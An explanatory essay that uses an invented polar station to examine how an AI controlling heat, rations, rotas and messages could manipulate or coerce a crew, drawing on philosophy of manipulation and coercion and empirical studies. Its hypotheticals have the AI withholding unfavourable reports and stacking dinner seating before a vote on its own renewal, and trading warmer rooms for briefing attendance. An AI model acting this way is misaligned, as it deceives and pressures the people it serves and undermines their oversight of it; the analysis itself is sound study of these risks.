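# How an AI That Controls a Group's Surroundings Can Shape Its Beliefs, Loyalties and Ranks, and When That Is Wrong

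## What it means for an AI to run the setting a group lives in

An AI runs a group's surroundings when the members rely on it for much of their information, supplies, tasks and contact with one another. It can change what they believe, whom they trust and who ranks above whom. It can do this without arguing with anyone, because people also draw conclusions from what they see, whom they work with and what they get. Some of this influence is harmless or welcome, but some would count as manipulation or coercion, and philosophers, social scientists and AI researchers disagree about where to draw the lines.

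### The polar station

In this invented case, sixteen people spend the winter at a polar research station: four technicians, a plumber, a cook, a doctor and nine scientists, one of whom is the station leader. The last plane leaves in February and the next one lands in November. An AI sets the heat in each room, releases rations from the store and draws up the work rota. It also picks which outside news reaches the crew and carries every message they send to one another. The leader can ask it to change any of this, but nobody can run the heating or the satellite link without it.

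Apart from the AI, the case closely resembles Concordia, a French-Italian station on the Antarctic plateau. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* (Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith, 2018) reports that 15 or 16 people live there in winter, with much the same mix of trades as in the case. Aircraft and vehicles can reach the station only from November to February. When Sandal and colleagues collected their data, the crew had a satellite telephone, restricted email and no internet. *Human social isolation and stress*, a systematic review, points out that people cannot end their isolation early during an Antarctic winter, even if they want or need to.

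Crews in such places change over a winter even without an AI. In *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) followed twelve people at Concordia for ten months, using questionnaires and chest-worn sensors that recorded who was near whom. Loneliness and conflict rose, cohesion fell, and the French and Italians increasingly kept to their own national groups. When crew members spent more time near others, they also tended to report more conflict and more suspicious thoughts. The study covered only one crew, and earlier research on three crews at the South Pole found that they developed quite differently from one another. A crew that splits into camps under an AI's management might therefore have split anyway, so blaming the AI requires some idea of how the winter would have gone without it.

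### Four channels of influence

The station AI can affect people through what it says, what it lets them learn, what it gives or withholds, whom it brings together, and how it ranks them. Each of these could change a belief, a loyalty (whom a person trusts and sides with) or a hierarchy (who has status and a say).

Researchers have measured speech the most. If the AI tells the plumber that there is little spare fuel, he may come to believe it. If it agrees warmly with his complaints about the doctor, he may trust the AI more and the doctor less. If it refers every question about the boiler to the youngest technician, she gains standing that the group never voted to give her. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which conversation with an AI shifted people's beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points, compared with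 9 points for conversation with another person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI also beat expert persuaders, though its advantage was much smaller months later. The advantage appears to come from the amount of information the AI packs into a conversation, and some of the models tested were far less accurate than the humans.

Such effects may be smaller outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons: reaching people costs money, people hear competing views, and a false belief does them more harm in real life than in a study. The station's AI reaches everyone without paying for it and has few competitors, which should make its influence stronger. But a technician who wrongly believes that a pump works may freeze, so he has more reason to check than someone answering questions online. Whether the AI's reach or his motive to check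 matters more probably depends on whether he is able to check.

The AI can control what people learn without ever telling a lie. It might pass on a report that the polar programme faces cuts but leave out the vote that reversed them. It might delay a message for a day, so that the friend who sent it seems to have forgotten. If it sends the weather forecast to one scientist before anyone else, the others will start asking her before they plan anything.

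In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) had 2,520 people play a voting game between two equal teams to test how much the arrangement of information can sway a group. Players earned most if their own team reached a super-majority, less if the other team did, and nothing if neither did. Each player could see the voting intentions of only some of the others. According to MIT News' *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters*, each side won about a quarter of the games when players saw an unbiased sample, and the rest ended in deadlock. The researchers then placed some members of one team where they mostly saw opponents. Those players thought their side was losing, and many switched their votes to avoid a deadlock. The favoured side won up to 60 percent of the time. The games usually lasted four minutes and the players had little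 at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real community. But an AI that decides whose opinions each person hears before a crew votes on fuel rationing could sway the vote in the same way.

People draw conclusions from how heat, food and shifts are allocated. Smaller portions suggest that the stores are low, whether or not they are. In *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior* (Claure, Kim and colleagues, 2023), 232 people played a two-player version of Tetris in which an allocator, presented as either a human or an AI, handed out the turns. Players who got fewer turns felt more distant from both the allocator and their partner, so an allocation can damage loyalty between two people even when neither of them made it. The type of allocator also affected perceived rank, as players who got more turns saw their partner as less dominant when the allocator was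 an AI than when it was a human. *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2024), a summary of the same line of work, reports that people whom a machine favours feel empowered over their teammates.

*Robot Assisted Tower Construction* (2018) found a similar strain in teams that built a tower with an industrial robot. Teammates thought worse of their relationship when the robot divided resources unequally. All of these studies used short tasks, and a winter of uneven heating could strain the crew's relationships much more. It could also strain them less, if the crew work out what the machine is doing and unite against it.

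The rota determines who spends time with whom. A doubter who always works with two believers hears one side of every question. Friends on opposite shifts drift apart. Whoever the AI names as shift lead, or puts at the top of a weekly performance list, gains some authority over the rest. The rota's effects are less predictable than they look, since the Concordia data suggest that more time together can go with more mistrust. The AI can also put itself between people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that as more of a person's relationships are with AI, other people influence that person less, and that whoever centrally controls the AI agents could then steer many people at once. If all sixteen confide mainly in the station AI, only the AI knows what each of them thinks of the others.

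Outside a station, different institutions usually hold these powers. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) sorts power by kind. Economic power is the ability to allocate or withhold resources, and it is exercised through markets, banks and supply chains. Epistemic power is control over data and information systems, and research institutions and information networks hold much of it. Physical power, which includes control over movement and access to places, belongs to armies, police and whoever runs critical infrastructure. The station AI has some of each, which removes an ordinary protection. Elsewhere, a worker whose employer misleads her can normally read a newspaper that the employer does not own.

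### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion, dependence and exit

Rational persuasion changes someone's mind with honest reasons that the person can check and reject. The AI persuades the crew rationally if it shows them the fuel readings, explains why it wants to close a corridor, and leaves them free to measure the tank and disagree.

Manipulation bypasses or misuses a person's judgment. The AI manipulates the cook if it times a frightening but irrelevant alarm to stop him asking about the store records.

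Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute the border between the two. Their working definition of manipulation is influence that serves some goal without the person's full awareness or understanding. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) also consider whose interests the influence serves. In their example, an AI agent nudges someone to stand up. The nudge supports that person if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if the agent gives it mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules.

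Judging an AI's influence by whether a person is aware of it can give a different answer from judging it by whether it serves her interests. Suppose the station AI notices that one astronomer has stopped eating with the others, and puts her on kitchen duty with the two people she likes best. She benefits, but doesn't know that the AI grouped them on purpose. This looks like manipulation by the first test and tact by the second. Rival philosophical accounts of manipulation classify such cases in still other ways.

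Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off than a baseline, so that refusing is not a reasonable option. The baseline is the situation used for comparison when judging whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. "Take the night shift or your room goes cold" is coercive if everyone normally has a warm room. Jenkins and colleagues define coercion more widely, as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives. Their definition doesn't require a threat, so the polar night could count as coercive because it has already removed most alternatives. Keeping the threat in the definition makes it easier to separate the AI's actions from the effects of the weather.

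Here, a person is dependent when they rely on the controlling party for things they need and have no good substitute for it. All sixteen people at the station depend on the AI for heat from the first day, but other kinds of dependence grow over time. Jenkins and colleagues describe how people who come to trust an agent tell it more and rely on it more, which shifts power towards the agent, sometimes too gradually for anyone to notice.

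Exit means being able, in practice and without undue hardship, to leave the setting or do without the AI. Leaving can be possible early and impossible later. Two members of the crew that Cantisani and colleagues studied went home on medical grounds after the first round of measurements, and replacements came in. Whether a crew can do without the AI depends on how the station was built. A hand-operated heating valve and a second radio would give the crew a partial exit in midwinter, when no aircraft can land.

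### Where the AI's aims come from

Suppose the station leader's two loudest critics, both technicians, never share a shift all winter. No one could tell the reason from the rota alone.

The programme's office at home may have ordered the AI to keep them apart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that AI can change power relations among people while behaving exactly as its operators intend. Its obedience should therefore mainly reassure the people who give it orders, and it may be unclear who those people are. Jenkins and colleagues identify several parties who may be behind an agent's influence, including users who turn their agents on other people and outsiders who hijack an agent with planted instructions. Advertisers, platform operators and developers can also shape its behaviour through default settings and contract terms.

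The AI may also separate the critics without any such order, because doing so serves a goal it acquired in training. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may reward a model for manipulating its raters. An AI trained to keep reported morale high might find that critics who never meet file fewer complaints. Someone could also plant a goal deliberately, and the AI would then in effect be following a human order that the operator does not know about. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that such tampering is feasible in practice, and some experts expect ordinary security measures to prevent it.

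The separation may also be a side effect. The station needs one technician awake at all hours, and the two critics have the same qualifications, so the scheduling rule keeps them apart. Nobody intended the political result, and the AI wasn't trained to produce it. Deployed products have had similar side effects. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which AI products that developers had optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence. The AI's reputation alone may also influence the crew. If they assume that the system has thought of everything, they may stop proposing alternatives. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) concludes that an AI's perceived authority can change behaviour with no coercion, no recommendation and no change in incentives.

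The source of the aim affects both who is to blame and how to fix the problem. If someone gave an order, the crew can hold that person to account, at least once they can get home. If the AI learned the goal in training, it needs to be tested and retrained. Side effects are the easiest to miss because no one intended them, and whether they can count as manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires an intention.

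### What kinds of evidence exist

No study has observed a powerful AI in full control of a human community. Philosophical argument can show what would make the rota wrong, but not whether it would work. Researchers can use formal models to derive what an AI with a given goal would do to people whose wants it can change, under assumptions about how wants change. Records of closed institutions, including the "total institutions" in which one authority runs all of residents' daily life, show real dependence over months and years, but on human staff rather than an AI.

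Controlled experiments put an AI in control of a group's surroundings, but they usually let it influence people through only one channel at a time, for minutes or hours, and the participants can quit. Records of deployed chatbots and of software that manages workers cover longer periods of ordinary life, but the people in them can mostly log off or go home, and outside researchers see little of the companies' data. Case reports follow individuals closely but can rarely show what caused what.

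Researchers cannot just run the missing study. Bengio and colleagues say ethical concerns make it harder to test manipulation under realistic conditions, and a faithful test of the station case would need participants who could not leave. Even at Concordia, crew members could drop out of the research at any time by taking the battery out of the sensor.

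## Philosophical accounts of manipulation

Most philosophers place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates this question from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. The two are still connected. For example, if manipulation covered every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and were always wrong, then dressing up for a job interview would be wrong.

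Two acts by the station AI show how the definitions differ. In June the crew will vote on whether the AI should run the station again next winter. Before the vote, the AI passes on ten true, favourable reports from other sites with similar systems and holds back four true reports of breakdowns. It also draws up the dinner seating plan and puts the plumber, who opposes the proposal, with four people who support it. Nobody at the table is lying or following a script.

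### Bypassing or subverting reason

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason would exclude many of its most familiar kinds, such as guilt trips, which don't skip deliberation. The definition would cover subliminal advertising if it worked as well as people imagine, because the message would change what someone bought without entering their deliberation. Neither act at the station bypasses reason in this way. The crew read the reports and think about them, and the plumber listens to his neighbours and argues back.

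Counting any non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad, because it would include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs. A manipulator can also appeal to reason throughout. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician learns that voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, but she doesn't care about the environment at all. She seems to have manipulated the voters even though they reasoned well.

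Massimo Renzo defends a revised version of the link between manipulation and reason. He argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons, rather than bypassing it, so that people fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. A defender of this view could answer Gorin that the politician is a hypocrite but not a manipulator, since her voters act on good reasons.

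Renzo's version fits the news selection well. The crew may reason competently from the ten reports to a wrong conclusion because the sample is skewed. The seating plan is harder to classify. The plumber's reasoning hasn't failed if a good argument at dinner changes his mind, but he votes for the wrong reason if he gives in because he wants to eat in peace. The encyclopedia also notes that philosophers mean several things by "reasons". The plumber may have good reason to vote yes given what he knows, and good reason to vote no given the four reports he has never seen.

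### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's 1996 account holds that beliefs, desires and emotions are subject to standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. A person acts manipulatively when they try to make someone else's mental states fall short of these standards. Deception is therefore only one kind of manipulation, and others include making someone feel undeserved guilt and drawing their attention to something trivial.

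The news selection is manipulative on this account, even though every report is true, if the AI is trying to give the crew a false picture or keep their attention off the breakdowns. Defenders of trickery accounts disagree about whether the resulting belief must be faulty in the influencer's view or faulty in fact. If the AI wrongly considers the breakdown reports irrelevant, the crew end up with a faulty belief that the AI did not try to cause.

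Nagging is a problem for Noggle's original account. A teenager who pesters a parent for a new phone needn't cause any false belief or misplaced emotion, but many people would call the pestering manipulative. Noggle replied in 2025 with what he calls the Mistake Account, arguing that this kind of pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which is a mistake in choosing rather than in believing. The plumber would make such a mistake if he voted yes just to end the arguments while still thinking no was the better vote. But pressure may not always work this way, since a parent who buys the phone may sensibly decide that peace is worth the cost of the phone.

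Others treat pressure as manipulative when it falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. Refusing would be awkward and difficult but not overwhelmingly hard, so Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation rather than coercion. If the other diners keep sighing at the plumber's objections, the seating plan puts him under similar pressure, although the diners apply the pressure and the AI only arranges it. The news selection doesn't put pressure on anyone.

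That last result shows why manipulation can't always be a form of pressure. In *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello without any pressure by dropping a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife. Most defenders of the pressure view accept this and claim only that non-coercive pressure is one way to manipulate. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition accordingly includes both deception and playing on a supposed weakness. A two-part definition like this covers more cases, but it doesn't explain what the two parts have in common.

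### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. The target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects this definition but explains its appeal. Persuasion and coercion happen in the open, so hiddenness would neatly separate manipulation from both.

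The news selection is a clear case of hidden influence. The crew know the AI chooses their news, but they can't see what it has left out and have no other link to the outside world. The seating plan is also a hidden influence as long as the plumber believes the places are random.

Guilt trips are again the standard counterexample. In Anne Barnhill's case, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is dangerous. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels. Janice may know exactly what he is doing. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can call Mike's behaviour coercion, though it would be very mild. They can also say that manipulators need only intend to hide their influence, but Susser and his co-authors hold that manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of the influence.

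Klenk's deeper objection is that if manipulation has to stay hidden, whether it happens depends on how alert the target is. The plumber could undo it by working out the seating plan. This might suggest that victims are at fault for not noticing, and that the remedy is to educate them rather than restrain the manipulator. The objection seems weaker than Klenk suggests. Someone who tells a lie that everyone sees through has still done something wrong, even though nobody was deceived. Similarly, the AI could be at fault for a failed attempt at manipulation.

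### Indifference to reasons

Klenk defines manipulation by how the manipulator chooses the method. Someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. One test is whether they would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk first called this "careless" influence, but he now speaks of indifference because, he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" suggested lazy people rather than clever schemers.

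Suppose the AI seats the plumber with four supporters because people surrounded by supporters tend to change their votes. The seating plan is manipulative even if he hears excellent arguments at dinner, because the AI would have seated him there whether or not the arguments were good. The plan wouldn't be manipulative if the AI had chosen those four because they had maintained similar systems and could answer his questions.

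The news selection suggests a gap in Klenk's definition. An AI might pick the ten favourable reports because they give the crew real reasons to vote yes. It would be hiding every reason to vote no, but on a literal reading it would not be manipulating the crew, because it would care about revealing reasons for the vote it wanted. The definition probably needs a further condition about reasons against.

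Critics are more likely to complain that the account counts too much as manipulation. Many shop assistants don't care whether their sales talk shows customers what reasons they have to buy, and parents often get small children to do things without explaining why. Klenk accepts that all this is manipulation, but he uses the word in a morally neutral sense and leaves open which cases are wrong. This reply is consistent, but it means that calling the station AI manipulative would no longer be much of a criticism.

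### How much the choice of account matters

Suppose that before the vote the AI puts up a notice disclosing that four unfavourable reports exist, and that the plumber is sitting with supporters because this may win his vote. If manipulation is hidden influence, the notice ends the manipulation in the seating plan and at least weakens it in the news selection. On the trickery view, the notice partly corrects the false picture, though the crew still can't read the four reports. The pressure at the dinner table remains, and the AI is still using whatever wins votes. A rule that an AI must disclose its influence would therefore solve most of the problem on the hidden-influence account, but little of it on others.

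Being unable to avoid influencing people doesn't justify using that influence deliberately to get a particular result. The AI's defenders might say that the plumber has to sit somewhere, and that any choice of news leaves something out. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence with the example of a man on a crowded underground train, who can't avoid bumping into people but isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

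Philosophers also disagree about whether rearranging someone's surroundings is manipulation. Rudinow describes a man who fakes a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. The police officer who brings him in believes the act, while the psychiatrist doesn't but has to admit him under the hospital's rules. The man has changed the officer's beliefs but only the psychiatrist's situation. Claudia Mills would restrict "manipulation" to a subset of influences on the mind, which probably excludes the seating plan, while Barnhill includes changes to a situation that then change someone's attitudes. Influencing a mind is hard to separate from changing a situation in *Othello*, where Iago works on Othello's mind by moving a handkerchief.

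Some philosophers conclude that no exact definition is possible. Shlomo Cohen argues that acts are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble clear cases. Barnhill suggests that for practical purposes people should identify the feature that troubles them and ask whether it is objectionable. This is sensible advice for the station. The complaint about the news is that the crew can't find out what is missing, and the complaint about dinner is that the AI is using the plumber's companions to wear him down.

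### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

All of this assumes that the AI can "try" or "care" in the relevant sense. Jongepier and Klenk report Marcia Baron's argument that manipulation needs some intention, because it would sound strange to apologise for having manipulated a friend without meaning to or realising it. But Baron requires only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants, together with recklessness about how one does it, and she allows that manipulators may not be aware of their aim. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, whose extravagant presents make the relatives who neglect her feel guilty. Joan seems to be manipulating them even though she doesn't consciously intend this.

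Software can produce the same pattern with even less intention behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases votes for a candidate or time spent on a platform. It may settle on tactics that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is that manipulation requires intention, so the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. Sven Nyholm instead calls such influence "manipulation-like". The designers could also be to blame for not taking enough care to prevent such tactics.

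Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson look for an account of manipulation that doesn't require intention. Their post *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* shows why dropping the requirement isn't enough. In one example, someone's behaviour gives a man called Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early days of a former relationship. This bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. An account without intentions therefore has to count the algorithm as manipulative without also counting Daniel's case as manipulation, and the four philosophers are optimistic that such an account is possible.

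*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests concentrating on influence that isn't accidental, which may be enough to separate the two. Daniel's reaction was an accident. The station AI would keep seating the plumber with supporters as long as this won votes and would stop if it didn't, so its influence isn't accidental, whether or not it has a mind. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* focuses on the target instead, and argues that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Technology can make injustice possible, so on this view it can manipulate people whatever is going on inside it.

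Klenk once argued that most AI systems couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons, and so might be unable to aim at revealing reasons to anyone. On his account, this might seem to make every machine a manipulator. The argument is now dated, since *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) lists reasoning among the abilities that language models gained as they grew. A model that can set out reasons might still choose its words by their effect, but this now has to be tested case by case. Klenk also observes that people tend to treat such a system's output as if it came from someone with intentions, even when they don't believe it did. The plumber may therefore feel manipulated, or feel sincerely advised, however philosophers settle the question.

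### Four criteria for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask what an investigator could measure. They describe four criteria that might be used to define manipulation, and explain why each is hard to apply.

The first is incentives. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. At the station, one would check whether the AI could increase its reward by changing someone's mind. If its training rewarded yes votes, for example, it could do this by using the seating plan to change the plumber's opinion and therefore his vote. The incentive is greater when influence takes little effort, and when the AI plans over months rather than hours. But a system may never learn to exploit an incentive, and one without any incentive could behave manipulatively by chance or by imitating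 manipulative people in its training data.

Carroll and colleagues hold that a system intends a behaviour, whether or not the system is conscious, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some goal. Investigators can rarely read a system's plans directly, but they can change its circumstances and watch how it adapts. Suppose the station leader rearranges the shifts so that the supporters can no longer eat with the plumber. If the AI then puts the plumber on their work crew, and on their cleaning rota when the leader blocks that too, it appears to be seeking influence over him. Carroll and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

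Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them about it is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt them to agree that something happened. Investigators could instead test how well people can predict what the system will do, but even its designers may not fully understand the system.

Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. People change without being manipulated, often for the better, so a large change from someone's original state isn't necessarily harm. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how people would have changed on their own. This would be difficult at the station, since Antarctic crews can grow apart over a winter even without an AI. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* also notes that owners of deployed systems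 rarely let outsiders study them, because the findings could damage their reputation. An investigator can use the four criteria to decide what to look for, but they don't specify how much of each is enough.

### What makes manipulation wrong

Harm is the simplest explanation of why manipulation is wrong, but few philosophers think it is the whole explanation. Manipulation often harms people, but the plumber might be better off with the AI in charge next winter and still have a fair complaint about how it got his vote.

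Many say instead that manipulation undermines autonomy, meaning roughly a person's ability to govern their own life. Some cases are awkward for this view too. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend seems to support her autonomy, yet helping her without manipulation would have been better. A defender of the view can reply that the friend briefly undermines her autonomy to protect it later.

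Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that autonomous people would accept some manipulation, as they do in courtship. Her critics reply that false beliefs make people less able to reach their own chosen goals. The critics have the better case at the station. The plumber casts his own vote, but if he wants a safe winter, the missing reports make it harder for him to vote for one. Courtship also differs from the station because people can usually walk away from it.

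A third explanation, with roots in Kant, is that manipulators treat people as things to operate. Mills says that manipulators use reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Renzo says that they turn a person's capacity to act on reasons into a tool for the manipulator's purposes. He thinks this is true even of manipulation for someone's own good, because the manipulator still decides for that person which goal to pursue and how. This explains the complaint about the seating plan better than harm or autonomy does, since it applies even if the plumber benefits and knows what is happening. It is less clear how a system without attitudes could disrespect the plumber. His complaint may be against whoever trained the system to treat his vote as something to maximise.

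Two other accounts focus on what the AI owes the crew. Patricia Greenspan argues that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a particular relationship, so a system whose job is to keep people informed may wrong them by leaving out something a salesman could acceptably omit. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful cases infringe some other right. The crew could plausibly claim a right to the four missing reports, but it is harder to say what right the seating plan infringes. This is a general difficulty for her view.

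Hardly anyone thinks manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Some philosophers hold that manipulation always counts against an act, though other considerations can outweigh it. Others hold that there is only a presumption against it, which some situations cancel completely, as when a footballer feints. Baron combines these views, holding that some manipulation isn't wrong at all and that a greater good can outweigh the wrongness of the rest. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put one another at ease.

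The difference matters when honest persuasion would also work. Suppose gas is leaking near the station's kitchen, the cook won't leave his bread, and the AI gets him out by exaggerating the danger. If manipulation always counts against an act, the AI should have tried the plain facts first, time permitting. If the emergency cancels the presumption against manipulation, the AI had no moral reason to prefer the plain facts.

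### Manipulating a group

Most of these definitions describe one party influencing another. A group is different because its members check their beliefs against one another's. If the AI misleads only the cook, the doctor may have read something else and can correct him. An AI that controls everyone's news and contacts can also interfere with that correction.

Suppose the plumber thinks the AI's plan is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that each of his four companions, judging independently, would be right 70 percent of the time. Each opinion in favour should then multiply the odds that the plan is safe by 7/3, so four of them raise the odds from even to about 30 to 1. But if all four relied on the same ten reports, their agreement may count for little more than one opinion, which would put the odds near 7 to 3. If the AI would have chosen favourable reports and favourable companions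 whether or not the plan was safe, their agreement is no evidence of safety and the odds remain even. A plumber who still concludes 30 to 1 has reasoned correctly from what he can see, but he is mistaken about how the evidence reached him, and he can't correct that by asking the people at his table.

The AI could also influence what members believe about one another. Klenk retells an example by Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville, set in the Second World War. American soldiers would fight only if they all knew that nobody would defect, and knew that the others knew it. Japanese propaganda promised good treatment to African American defectors. African American soldiers knew the promise was false, but white soldiers couldn't be sure that they knew, or that other white soldiers trusted their African American comrades. The army withdrew the African American units. The propaganda worked without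 persuading anyone to defect, because it damaged the soldiers' confidence in one another.

The station AI could do something similar without a false promise. Suppose five people have doubts about the plan and the AI seats each of them with supporters at meals. Each might conclude that no one else has doubts and keep quiet, which would make the other doubters feel more alone. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk observes that people often share fake news to show which group they belong to rather than to inform anyone. Supporters might repeat favourable stories for the same reason, so the AI would only need to supply the stories and the audience.

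*Online manipulation* lists opacity and lack of user control among the things that make manipulation harder to avoid or contest. Both are worse when one system runs every channel people might use to compare notes. But the station AI can't fully control such comparison, because sixteen people in one building can push the tables together and ask who has doubts. A show of hands would tell the five that they aren't alone, though it wouldn't recover the missing reports. Comparing notes would be harder for a community of thousands that relied on an AI for most of its contact.

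## Consent, coercion and domination when one party controls the surroundings

Coercion can be completely open, unlike many kinds of manipulation. Someone who controls heat, food or contact can change what people do by attaching conditions to those goods, even if the people understand exactly what is happening. Whether this counts as coercion depends largely on what one compares the conditions with.

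### Threats, offers and baselines

Modern discussion of coercion starts with a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies into six conditions. Suppose a boss coerces a worker into staying out of a union. He wants to stop her joining, and he tells her he will do something that would make joining worse for her than not joining. She believes him and doesn't join, partly to avoid what he announced. On Nozick's account, if she joins anyway, the boss has only attempted coercion. Grant Lamond and others disagree, because they treat coercion as a technique for controlling people, whether or not it works.

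Most philosophers hold that threats coerce and offers don't, but the two have the same form. A robber and a drug company can both say "your money or your life". We can tell them apart by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, such as what normally happens. The robber's victim gets hurt if she keeps her money. People can normally keep their money without getting hurt, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent's customer gets no holiday if he doesn't pay, but people don't normally get free holidays, so the agent is making an offer.

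"Normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In an example from Nozick, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with the usual morning, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat one another. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener calls the first standard the statistical baseline and the second the moral baseline.

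Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two diverge. The slave would prefer the baseline without beatings, so he faces a threat. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge. But if they always mattered, an electricity company would be coercing a customer who wanted free power by threatening to cut him off for not paying.

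Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) relies on the moral baseline and adds a second test. The proposer must threaten to make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and the threat must leave her no reasonable choice but to give in. Threatening to break a man's window unless he signs a contract meets the first test but probably fails the second, since he could refuse and claim the cost of the window. The approach has more trouble with legitimate force. A police officer who tells an armed man to drop his gun or be shot may not be violating anyone's rights, yet it seems odd to deny that she is coercing him.

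### Extra heat for attending briefings

Suppose the station AI has kept the bedrooms at 16°C for weeks. The staff handbook promises 20°C whenever there is enough fuel, and there is enough. The AI then announces that it will heat the rooms of everyone who attends its weekly briefing to 20°C and leave the others at 16°C.

Residents who stay away get a room at 16°C. Their rooms are already that cold, so on the statistical baseline the AI is making an offer. But the handbook entitles them to 20°C, so on the moral baseline anyone who stays away loses four degrees, and the AI is making a threat. Nozick's solution is to use the baseline that residents would prefer, which is the one with the warmer room, so the proposal counts as a threat.

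The threat may still not amount to coercion. A bedroom at 16°C is unpleasant, but a resident who hates the briefings can skip them and put on a jumper, so she has a reasonable alternative, which she wouldn't have at 4°C. Whether the threat is coercive also depends on what the AI asks for. The threat of a freezing room could justify sitting through a dull briefing, but would hardly justify falsifying a safety record that other people's lives depend on.

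This case is easy because the handbook specifies what the residents are owed. Suppose instead that the fuel allows only 16°C for everyone, but the generator gives off enough spare heat to warm four more rooms. No resident has a particular claim to one of those rooms, so the AI's proposal looks more like an offer. Residents could still object that the spare heat belongs to all of them and that the AI shouldn't use it to get itself an audience. Whether this makes the proposal a threat depends on what fair sharing requires, which the theory of coercion doesn't determine.

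The AI might also announce nothing and warm the rooms of people who attend, until the others notice. Nozick's definition requires the coercer to communicate a claim, and it is unclear whether a pattern that residents work out for themselves counts as communication. Scott Anderson's account fits this case better. He says one party coerces another by using a large difference in power to constrain what the other can do.

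### How the AI can move the baseline

Now suppose the bedrooms were at 20°C in February and the AI lowered them by one degree a month until they reached 16°C in June. The scheme would have been a threat on either baseline if the AI had announced it in February, because anyone who stayed away would have dropped from 20°C to 16°C. By lowering the heat and waiting until June, when the residents expect 16°C, the AI has turned the same scheme into an offer on the statistical baseline.

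Harry Frankfurt distrusted comparisons with the normal course of events for a different reason. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, explains it with the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Someone who judges by comparison with the past can therefore mistake an offer for a threat, as well as miss a real threat. Unlike the residents, who had a right to the old temperature, the customers had no right to the old price.

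David Zimmerman compares an offer with what the person could have had without the offerer's interference, a baseline that doesn't depend on rights. In his example, an employer offers a destitute person on an island a job at very low pay, while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. The job is better than starving, but Zimmerman's comparison is with what she could have had if the employer hadn't interfered. By that standard the station AI's offer would be coercive even if there were no handbook, because the rooms would have stayed warm if the AI had left the heating alone.

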